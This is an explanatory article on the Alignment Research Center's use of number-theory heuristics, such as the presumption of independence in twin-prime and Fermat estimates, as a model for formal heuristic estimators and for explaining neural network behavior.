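# Number-theory heuristics as a model for explaining neural network behavior

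## How mathematicians estimate what they cannot prove

Number theorists, who study the whole numbers, can often reliably estimate quantities about which they can prove very little. They treat events as independent until someone finds a reason they are not. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposes using the same practice as a model for explaining why a neural network behaves as it does.

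A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of fixed numbers called weights. The network combines these with an input, such as a sentence or an image, in a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on a large set of examples. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, developers can read every number in a network and still be unable to tell why it works. Most of what they know about its behavior comes from sampling, which means running it on many inputs and averaging the results.

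Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 and is its executive director. Before that, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. The OpenAI Foundation, which has since appointed him to its board, credits him with foundational work on training models from human feedback. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, notes ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical.

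A heuristic argument is deductive except for default assumptions, such as independence, and it yields a best guess instead of a proof. ARC wants to borrow this kind of argument. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the method as assuming a lack of structure by default, then giving a best guess in light of whatever structure someone has pointed out. Number theory is a good place to judge the method because mathematicians can often check the guess against an exact count or a later proof.

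### Counting twin primes

A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. According to the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N whole numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, ln N is about 13.8, so roughly 7 percent of numbers are prime.

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many such pairs. To estimate how many lie below N, we need the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime, and nobody knows how to calculate it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, instead use a default estimate, following a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture* (2012). Their presumption of independence says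 that if we have estimates for the chances of A and of B but know nothing about how they are related, we should estimate the chance of both as the product. Each number has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, so the estimate is 1/(ln N)² for each pair and N/(ln N)² pairs in all, which grows without limit as N increases. If we also treat different pairs as independent of one another, the estimated probability that the conjecture is true is 1.

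The estimate needs a correction, because x and x + 2 are related in ways that are easy to find. If x is a prime above 2 it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked blindly. That doubles the estimate. Division by 3 pulls the other way. Two unrelated numbers would both escape divisibility by 3 with chance 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both escape only when x leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time. So the estimate shrinks by a factor of 3/4. For any odd prime p the same reasoning gives a factor of

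(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7, and soon becomes hard to tell from 1. All the factors together, including the 2, multiply to about 1.32.

One more refinement matters for real counts. The fraction N/(ln N)² applies the density of primes near N to all the numbers below N, although the smaller ones are prime more often. It is better to add up 1.32/(ln t)² over every t up to N, which makes the estimate an integral. For primes counted singly, AMS's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* makes the same comparison, and the integral follows the true count closely while the simple fraction is only fair. For twin primes below one million the plain fraction gives about 5,240 pairs, the corrected fraction about 6,920, and the corrected integral 8,248. The true number is 8,169. The reference page *Twin Primes* has counts for larger N as well:

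| N | Twin prime pairs below N | Corrected integral estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8,169 | 8,248 |
| 100 million | 440,312 | 440,368 |
| 10 billion | 27,412,679 | 27,411,417 |

The error falls from about 1 percent in the first row to less than a hundredth of a percent in the last. Dubner (2005), in *Twin prime statistics*, reports excellent agreement up to about 10¹⁶ and gives supporting statistics for numbers up to 10⁶⁰⁰. Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, describes how people who hunt for record primes use such estimates to work out how long a search might take before starting it.

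Proof has come much more slowly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang showed that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart, and other mathematicians soon cut that bound to 246, where it stayed for about twelve years. It then fell three times in a week, according to *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元. The Oxford mathematician Julia Stadlmann reached 240 on August 31, 2026, an AI system from the startup Axiom reached 212 on September 3, and OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 186 a few hours later. The twin prime conjecture, which requires a gap of 2, was still unproved in early December 2026. Christiano and colleagues say proof is slower because it has to rule out every correlation nobody has noticed, while a heuristic estimate only has to account for the known ones.

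### How the default fails

The same reasoning can go badly wrong. For pairs of neighbors, x and x + 1, that are both prime, the presumption of independence again gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. There is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbors is even. The correction procedure from the twin primes catches the mistake, but only if somebody thinks to check divisibility by 2. The chance that neither neighbor is divisible by 2 is zero, so the correction factor is 0 and the estimate becomes 0 too.

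Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two sources of uncertainty. The first is chance, which a probability can express. Their method expects about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be very surprising. (There are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091.) The second source is structure that everyone has overlooked. It makes the estimate defeasible, meaning that a consideration not yet noticed could overturn it. The probabilities from a heuristic argument do not account for this second source at all. The "probability 1" for infinitely many prime neighbors was calculated correctly from the default assumptions, but an elementary observation overturned it.

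### Fermat's equation and Euler's

Fermat's last theorem is a harder test of the heuristic. It states that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so we can check the heuristic's prediction against a known result.

In the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, let a be the larger of a and b. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ whole numbers. Of these, a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b up to a. About ka are perfect nth powers, where k is 1 less than the nth root of 2 (0.26 for cubes and 0.19 for fourth powers). If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of solutions for a given a is a × ka divided by aⁿ, or k/aⁿ⁻². The expected total is the sum of this over all values of a. For squares the sum grows quickly, and there are plenty of solutions, starting with 3² + 4² = 5². For cubes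 it grows without limit but extremely slowly. For fourth powers and above it converges to a small number. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of any solution at 2.8 percent for n = 4, 0.14 percent for n = 5, and 0.005 percent for all larger n together.

They then revise the estimate for n = 4 in several steps. Checking a = 6 by hand rules out one of the likelier places for a solution, because the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power. This lowers the estimate to 2.3 percent. Multiplying any solution through by a constant gives another, so they count only solutions without a common factor, which lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent. Both kinds of number are more concentrated toward the bottom of the range, which raises the chance of a match to 1.7 percent. Fourth powers leave only the remainders 0 and 1 when divided by 5, which raises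 it to 2.2 percent. These corrections have little effect compared with checking more small cases, because nearly all of the remaining probability is at small values of a. After a modest number of checks, they are 99.99 percent confident that no solution exists.

For cubes the method fails. It predicts infinitely many solutions, thinly spread: about one with numbers up to 100 and three with numbers up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. On the heuristic's own terms that has a chance of about 5 percent, which is suspicious but not damning. The explanation is an algebraic identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

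(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³

so any one solution produces a much larger one, which produces another, and so on forever. The heuristic had treated each value of a as a new and separate opportunity. As Christiano and colleagues explain, closer analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found the identity centuries before they had a proof of Fermat's theorem, but it is far from obvious, and nothing in the original estimate pointed toward it.

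An equation of Leonhard Euler's makes a useful comparison. In 1769 he conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. There are about N³ ways to choose three numbers up to N, and among numbers the size of N⁴ roughly one in N³ is a fourth power, give or take a constant. So each doubling of N should bring the same small expected number of solutions, just as it does for Fermat's cubes. The heuristic therefore predicts that Euler was wrong, but that counterexamples are rare. He was wrong. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is

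95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Christiano and colleagues regard the failure for cubes as specific to that equation and Euler's case as typical. They may well be right, but one example on each side is weak evidence of what is typical. The estimates for the two equations have the same form, and nobody could have told from the estimates alone which would turn out to be right.

### From examples to a rule

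Tao's blog post gives two general principles behind such arguments. His basic heuristic is that if there is no obvious reason for several events to be strongly correlated, we should expect them to behave as if they were independent. His advanced heuristic is that if there is an obvious correlation but we suspect no further one, we should expect independence after accounting for whatever causes the obvious correlation. The factor of 1.32 for twin primes comes from the advanced heuristic. We fix the remainders of x on division by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and presume independence for the rest. Christiano and colleagues keep both principles and want to turn them into something a computer could apply, which is difficult because the principles rely on words like "obvious" and "suspected".

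The closest thing to a formal version is a model that the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér introduced in 1936. It replaces the primes with a random set that includes each whole number x above 1 with probability 1/ln x. If a statement holds for such a set with high probability, it is probably true of the primes. The model is convenient but crude. It predicts too few twin primes, since it lacks the factor of 1.32, and it wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive whole numbers that are both prime. Mathematicians apply it mainly to "global" questions about the primes, which they identify informally. One possible fix is to allow any proven fact about the primes to be added and treat the primes as otherwise random. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is too permissive, because a clever choice of facts can then lead to any conclusion.

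Cramér's model also doesn't help with questions outside the primes. For example, SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 binary digits, and we might ask whether any 256-digit input produces all zeros. If we treat the output digits as unbiased and independent, each input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, so the probability that at least one produces all zeros is about 63 percent. This is the same reasoning as for twin primes, but it doesn't use a random model of the primes, so the authors look for a single principle from which Cramér's model would follow as a special case.

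Mathematicians can estimate the density of primes by presuming that divisibility by one prime is independent of divisibility by another. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides a random number with chance 1/p. If these events are independent, the chance that x is prime is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. This gives an equation relating the density of primes near x to the density of smaller primes, and its solution is 1/ln x, which agrees with the prime number theorem. The agreement makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the product over the actual primes is only about 0.56/ln x. Independence fails for the larger primes because every composite number up to x has a prime factor no greater than the square root of x, so primes above the square root rule out nothing new. A heuristic argument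 can therefore reach a correct answer even when its assumption is off by almost a factor of two.

### How far the practice reaches

The case for heuristic arguments depends more on a general pattern than on single successes. When mathematicians notice a regularity in the numbers, someone usually finds a reason for it later. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. The simple heuristic predicts an even split, but for almost every N, more of the primes below N leave remainder 3. Mathematicians took many decades to explain this. There are grounds to expect an even split among primes and their powers together, with suitable weights, rather than among the primes alone. The squares of odd primes, such as 9, 25 and 49, all leave remainder 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave remainder 3 to restore the balance.

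This explanation rests on a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how evenly the primes are spread. When Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022, the generalization had heuristic support but no proof. Levent Alpöge produced a proof in November 2026 with an AI model, in the language of the proof checker Lean, as Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Tao calls the proof enormous and expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it. The heuristic reasons, available long before the proof, were right in this case.

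Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities have an adequate heuristic explanation, and that a determined effort would produce one for most of the others within months or years. Many mathematicians have a similar attitude. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement likely, they mean that there is probably a reason for it.

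The 2022 paper roughly estimates how widely such arguments apply, using a random sample of the 105 pages then in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. The researchers judged that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. Cramér's model would cover about 30 percent and the kind of counting used for Fermat's equation about 6 percent, so most of the rest would need an argument tailored to the problem. The researchers thought an expert in the field could exceed 90 percent.

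The figure measures how often the authors expect to be convinced, not how often the arguments are right, and for open problems nobody can yet compare the two. There is also a selection effect, since a conjecture tends to become well known partly because mathematicians already have heuristic reasons to believe it. The authors ask readers not to take the number too seriously. Without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, they could not keep their own bias out of the judging or find out how often someone could make an equally convincing case for a false statement.

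## Turning these arguments into a formal estimator

Proofs already have a formal standard. A mathematician can write a proof in a fixed language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests every step. A proof settles the statement if the checker accepts it and otherwise leaves it as open as before.

Heuristic arguments have no equivalent of a proof checker, but in 2022 Christiano and colleagues described what one would look like. Their "heuristic estimator" is an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity. Unlike a proof checker, it always returns a number, even when it is given no arguments. It takes a set of arguments because no single one is conclusive. If one argument suggests a high value and another suggests a low one, the estimator has to combine them, and its guess changes as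 people add more. Like a proof checker, it only processes the arguments people supply and doesn't search for its own.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess is 4.5 for each and 90 for the sum. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

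### What a good estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that they want an estimator to have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | For a proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator has. |
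| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged. |
| Order and repetition | Rearranging or repeating the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y. |

The requirements on irrelevant arguments and on independence are still informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think X and Y are related" precisely enough for a program to apply them.

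An estimator needs to do more than agree with every proof about each quantity, because its estimates can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds it has. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The best bounds on AB are then 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2, and the same is true for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest are 0, so the true total is 1. If we instead treat A and B as independent fair coin flips, each product gets an estimate of 1/4 and the total is correct.

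An estimator should also accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing, and further arguments should then barely change its estimates. For the hash function SHA-256, one can easily find small facts that change the estimated probability of an all-zero output by around 2⁻²⁵⁶. An argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in codebreaking. If a clever input changed a candidate estimator's estimate by that much, the input would more likely be a trick than a discovery. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest testing candidates on a large private collection of informal arguments whose conclusions nobody expects to change.

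They don't require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that property seems obvious. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them. The estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. The same thing happened with the square roots, where the correct digit of √101 moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the true 78. No estimator can avoid this, because part of the truth can be misleading by chance.

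### A circuit with three inputs

Boolean circuits are a simple test case. Their inputs are 0 or 1, and gates combine them step by step. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of them is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. The simplest method works forward from the circuit's inputs and treats the two inputs of every gate as independent.

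Consider the circuit (x AND y) XOR (x AND z), where x, y and z are fair random bits. Each AND gate outputs 1 with chance 1/4. The XOR gate outputs 1 when one AND gate is on and the other is off, so if they are independent the estimate is

2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8

Now someone points out that both AND gates use x. When x is 0, both gates are off and the circuit outputs 0. When x is 1, the gates pass on y and z, which differ half the time. The new estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is correct. This is the same kind of correction as the one for remainders in the twin prime estimate.

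Another way to make the correction, which is easier to automate, is to store the covariance of the two AND gates, meaning the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Both gates are on only when x, y and z are all 1, which has chance 1/8. If the gates were independent, the chance would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the covariance is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. The chance that exactly one gate is on falls by twice the covariance, from 3/8 to the correct value of 1/4. With this one extra number, a program doesn't need to handle x separately.

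Christiano and colleagues work through a slightly larger circuit with the same flaw. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 30/64, but the true value is again 1/4.

### From covariances to cumulants

The same approach works for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add or multiply numbers. Here the inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The crudest method, mean propagation, tracks only an estimate of each gate's average output. For an addition gate, it adds the averages of the two inputs, which is exact. For a multiplication gate, it multiplies them, which is correct only if the two inputs are uncorrelated. For an input z, it therefore estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

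Covariance propagation also carries forward the variance of each gate and the covariance of each pair of gates. If those numbers are right, the average of a product is exact:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

In the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the two factors have averages 0 and 1, so mean propagation gives 0. But both factors contain z₂, which has variance 1, so their covariance is 1. Adding the covariance gives the correct average, 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

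The trouble starts at the next gate. To find the covariance of XY with another quantity W, we need to know how X, Y and W vary together, and the program has stored only pairs. Covariance propagation fills the gap by assuming that the three follow a joint normal distribution, which gives

Cov(XY, W) = E[X]Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]Cov(X, W)

We use a normal distribution because it has the maximum entropy for a given set of averages and covariances. Roughly, it adds the least structure beyond what we already know.

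Cumulants extend this default to larger groups. A cumulant measures the part of a joint relation among several variables that smaller groups of them do not account for. For one variable it is the average, and for two it is the covariance. For three it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

For example, let X and Y be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Each variable has mean 0 and any two are independent, so every term in the third cumulant after the first, E[XYZ], is 0. XYZ always equals 1, so the cumulant is 1. It measures a dependence among the three variables that a program storing only information about pairs would miss.

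Cumulant propagation works through the circuit gate by gate, computing the cumulants it has instructions to track and setting all the others to zero. A heuristic argument in this system is a list of groups of variables worth tracking, and the program combines several arguments by merging their lists. A good list saves a lot of computation, because a circuit with a million gates has about 500 billion pairs of gates and far more groups of three or four.

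### Negative squares

Cumulant propagation has every property in the table except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and nobody has computed Cov(X, Z). We want the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z)

The program sets the missing covariance, Cov(X, Z), to zero and returns −1.2, although a square can never be negative. The covariance can't be zero either, because X and Z both follow Y so closely that it must lie between 0.62 and 1.

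A better default in this case is the maximum-entropy guess, which multiplies the two known links, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and makes the average square +0.42. Christiano and colleagues think this is quite likely the right answer. The fix is practical for covariances because a program can always track every pair, though it then runs more slowly.

For higher cumulants they know of no such repair. Let X have variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, with its mean and its third and fifth cumulants all zero. If the program sets the sixth cumulant to zero, its estimate for the average of (100X − X³)² falls below −8,000. Maximum entropy doesn't help, because no distribution with these first five cumulants reaches the maximum entropy. We can get as close as we like to the entropy of a normal distribution by adding an ever smaller chance of an ever larger value, but the sixth cumulant then grows without limit.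 In other problems a maximum-entropy answer exists, but nobody knows how to approximate it in a reasonable time.

Christiano and colleagues argue against replacing negative estimates of a square with zero, because doing so discards everything that went into the estimate and returns the smallest value a square can have. For X − 2Y + Z, an estimate of zero would mean that the one uncomputed term exactly cancels the others. A simple version of this fix also breaks linearity, since the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2 while the estimate of the whole expression becomes 0.

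Ignoring the covariances that cause problems is no better. If A, B, C and D all have mean 0, and Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1, these covariances are a strong reason to expect ABCD to have a positive average. A program that ignored them to avoid problems might have to discard nearly all its information.

### Misleading selections of true arguments

Someone can also deliberately mislead an estimator by choosing which arguments to give it. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. If someone presents only those nine calculations, the other eleven digits stay at the default of 4.5, and the estimate rises from 90 to 109.5. Every calculation is correct, but the new estimate is much further from the true sum of 78.

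With only twenty digits, anyone can fix this by computing the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe infinite sums for which the problem never goes away. Each term is +1 or −1 at random, divided by a slowly growing power of its position. The sum almost certainly converges to a finite value, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator has been given, someone can push its estimate as high or as low as they like by choosing which terms to reveal next.

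Letting two opponents take turns doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third of the terms are worth +2 and the rest −1, with the same divisors. These values average to zero, but each argument for a high value raises the estimate more than each argument for a low one lowers it, so the debate drives the estimate toward infinity while the true sum stays finite. Proven upper and lower bounds on the quantity don't guarantee that the estimate converges either.

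A person who saw only high digits would suspect that they had been selected. An estimator could account for selection only if it had some information about where its arguments came from, and the definition doesn't include any. Christiano and colleagues believe the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities like these sums, but concede that it would call the whole project into question if it affected arbitrary quantities. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues still listed cherry-picking among the main obstacles. They mention penalizing each argument for the computations it contains, which would favor short explanations over long lists of convenient facts. This would help people search for good arguments, but a bad set could still mislead the estimator.

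### Errors that nobody can predict

The 2024 paper mainly looks for a further property that would rule out unreasonable estimators. It starts from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This idea comes from probability theory, where forecasters who expect to raise their forecast tomorrow should raise it today.

The most direct formal version is called iterated estimation. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set drawn from Π. The requirement is

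G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square-root example, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5. If we then use the estimator to predict its own estimate after the second digit, it should also return 90.5. That later estimate turns out to be 90, but we couldn't have predicted this from the first digit alone.

A related requirement, error orthogonality, is that the estimator should give an estimate of zero for the correlation between its error on Y and its estimate of any other quantity from the same arguments. Otherwise we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the other estimate.

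Christiano and colleagues find both requirements appealing but of little use in the search for an estimator. A programmer could probably meet the first by adding a special case that returns the current estimate whenever the estimator is given a question about its own future estimates. Nobody knows whether this would still work if the estimator must also be linear and respect proofs. Both requirements concern estimates of the estimator's own output, so they give little guidance on how it should treat simple inputs.

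So the researchers tried an outside standard, which they call accuracy. They choose a probability distribution over problems and require the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated, over that distribution, with certain known predictors. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent with mean 0, and suppose an estimator always returns 3c₂. Its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with its own estimates, but they are correlated with c₁, and adding 2c₁ would make the estimator exact. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several predictors, meets the accuracy standard automatically.

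The weights can be very hard to compute. For example, the average product of many jointly normal variables with mean 0 equals a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs, and a natural heuristic argument computes part of that sum. To merge two such partial sums by regression, a program has to count the pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, for which no efficient method is known. They conjecture that no other way of merging the two sums is both efficient and accurate.

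Their other test case, the permanent, went wrong in a different way. To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, you choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply them together, then add up the products for every possible choice. Three presumptions of independence give three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. The regression merge adds the row and column estimates, with equal weights, and subtracts a multiple of the grand-total estimate. For a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are 0 and the grand-total estimate is positive, so the merged estimate is negative, which is impossible for the permanent of a table with no negative entries. A natural alternative for such tables is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the grand-total estimate. The result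 is never negative, and here it is 0, the correct answer, but this method fails the accuracy standard.

The researchers took this as a reason to give up the standard rather than the sensible estimate. They were also uncomfortable with having to choose a distribution of problems, since the choice seemed arbitrary. They still thought a good estimator should satisfy some version of the principle, but they had no formal version they were happy with. ARC reported in 2024 that linearity and respect for proofs had held up over time but were not enough to determine how an estimator should behave. By then its researchers were working mostly on statistical models of a network's activations.

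### Whether one rule covers all these arguments

The search for an estimator assumes that there is a general rule to find. Christiano thinks it is reasonable to treat objects in general, not just primes, as random until someone notices structure in them. The 2022 paper supports this with examples from several fields. In one of them, fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table and move in random directions. It takes 60 numbers to describe their positions and velocities, and the exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to work with. If we treat the balls as independent, we only need to follow the distribution for a single ball, whose position and velocity take 4 numbers to describe. After 20 seconds, each ball is almost exactly as likely to be on the left as on the right.

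The argument can also fail in a way familiar from number theory. If all the balls happen to start well apart and moving almost straight up and down the table, they never collide and never leave the left half. The independent model is wrong here because, in it, every pair has a fresh chance to collide at each moment. Christiano and colleagues point out that in the pool-table, hash-function and prime-number examples, the presumption of independence is the only step that isn't ordinary deduction.

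A serious objection is that a single theory need not cover both statistics, where independence is a common assumption, and mathematics, where it often gives good guesses. For example, a whole number has a 1/6 chance of being divisible by 6 and a 1/10 chance of being divisible by 10. Multiplying these gives 1/60, but the true chance that it is divisible by both is 1/30, because both conditions require an even number. Among even numbers the chances are 1/3 and 1/5, and these do multiply correctly. But that is a provable fact about remainders, so nobody has to assume it, and calling it independence adds nothing to the proof.

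The twin prime conjecture has not been proved, so multiplying the probabilities still gives a good guess, and the theorems about gaps between primes came from quite different methods. On this view, the twin prime argument contains some logic and some statistics, but it isn't evidence of a system that unites them. The same doubt applies to circuits. Whether two groups of bits behave independently is a mathematical question that someone has to settle separately for each circuit. There may be no general default to formalize, and people may just have a habit of trying simple models first.

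ARC's best answer comes from circuits rather than primes. Checking a statement in elementary logic means checking whether a circuit outputs 1 on every input. Christiano and colleagues see their problem, estimating how often a circuit outputs 1, as the natural generalization. Explaining a circuit can also require both deduction and a presumption of independence. Suppose a circuit with many inputs and five output bits never outputs five zeros. For a random function, that would be an astonishing coincidence. Tracing the wiring then shows that the last output bit depends on only three of the inputs. Three bits have eight possible settings, so if the gates involved are otherwise unremarkable, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the last bit is always 1, which would rule out five zeros. The circuit's behavior is then unusual but no longer astonishing. Tracing the wiring is deduction, the 1 in 256 estimate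 presumes that the eight outputs are independent, and neither step explains much without the other.

This makes a combined theory worth looking for, but it doesn't show that one exists. So far, the candidates have tended to handle either statistics or logic, but not both. Cumulant propagation handles statistical relations well but contradicts a one-line proof that squares are never negative. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator for Boolean circuits, from Eric Neyman's 2024 doctoral dissertation, that is linear and respects proofs. It lists the constraints that the proofs impose and uses a standard optimization method to find numbers that satisfy them all, but its estimates shift when someone adds an argument that contains no information. We would expect this pattern if logic and statistics really are separate, but two failed designs are little evidence that a combined one is impossible.

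## What it would mean to explain a neural network this way

No known estimator meets all of these requirements, but Christiano described what one would be for in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. His example is induction, a behavior that researchers at Anthropic found in small language models. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, the model tends to predict B. Researchers usually explain this with a mixture of words, experiments and numbers, and Christiano wants something closer to a proof.

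A proof would start from the weights and show, for example, that on random text containing the pattern, the model predicts B 30 percent of the time. Christiano's kind of explanation also reasons from the weights to the output, but without the certainty of a proof. It might start with two vectors in the network that have a large inner product, meaning they point in roughly the same direction. From this one can infer, without running the model, that two activations will be correlated over the chosen distribution of inputs. That correlation leads to a conclusion about later activations, and so on until the argument reaches the output.

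A full proof is probably out of reach because it has to allow for every interaction between the parts of a network, including incidental ones. In ARC's example from an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to curves and passes its signal to a later neuron that also responds to curves. To prove anything about the later neuron from this connection, we would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. A heuristic argument can assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

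These explanations cover a behavior over a whole distribution of inputs. For a single output, Christiano thinks running the model is explanation enough. He expects the explanation of a behavior to be about as large as the model, or somewhat larger, while a proof would be much larger. The explanation might be a general skeleton with a trillion numbers filled in, which nobody could read. According to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, ARC hopes for one explanation per network that works for typical questions, with some extra advice for very specific ones.

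### Why sampling doesn't explain

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is more convincing evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1 than a heuristic argument would be, because a heuristic argument might overlook some consideration. But the test doesn't explain why the circuit outputs 1. We would get the same result if someone had scrambled the circuit with cryptographic methods that hide its structure and preserve its outputs. We would then have to unscramble it before we could find a short proof that it always outputs 1.

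A deductive estimate starts from the circuit's definition, while sampling starts from observed outputs and relies on the assumption that some common cause will make the unseen outputs similar. The problem with sampling isn't its use of random inputs, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs would give much the same estimate and no more insight.

A 2026 research update from ARC illustrates the difference with number theory. The task is to estimate what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Say we check 1,000 of them and find that 530 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 53 percent. A deductive estimator might start from 50 percent and presume that different numbers are independent, so the 1,000 checks don't change its estimate for the rest. It adds only the 30 cases beyond the expected 500, which raises the overall estimate to 50.000003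 percent.

The deductive estimate could be badly wrong if the presumption of independence fails. Its advantage, which is the main point for Christiano, is that it depends on stated reasons that someone can check again in a new case. A million successful runs don't show which internal fact made them succeed, so nobody can test whether that fact still holds on the next input.

### How much an explanation explains

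Not every deductive argument is a good explanation. We could prove that a circuit with 8 inputs always outputs 1 by trying all 256 combinations, but then each of the 256 steps would work out for no apparent reason. Christiano and colleagues suggest counting how much surprise remains after an explanation, including surprise at the explanation itself. Their rough first version scores an explanation as

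log(estimated probability of the behavior, given the explanation) − length of the explanation

so a good explanation removes more surprise than its own length adds. They don't think this exact formula is right, because some steps are more surprising than others.

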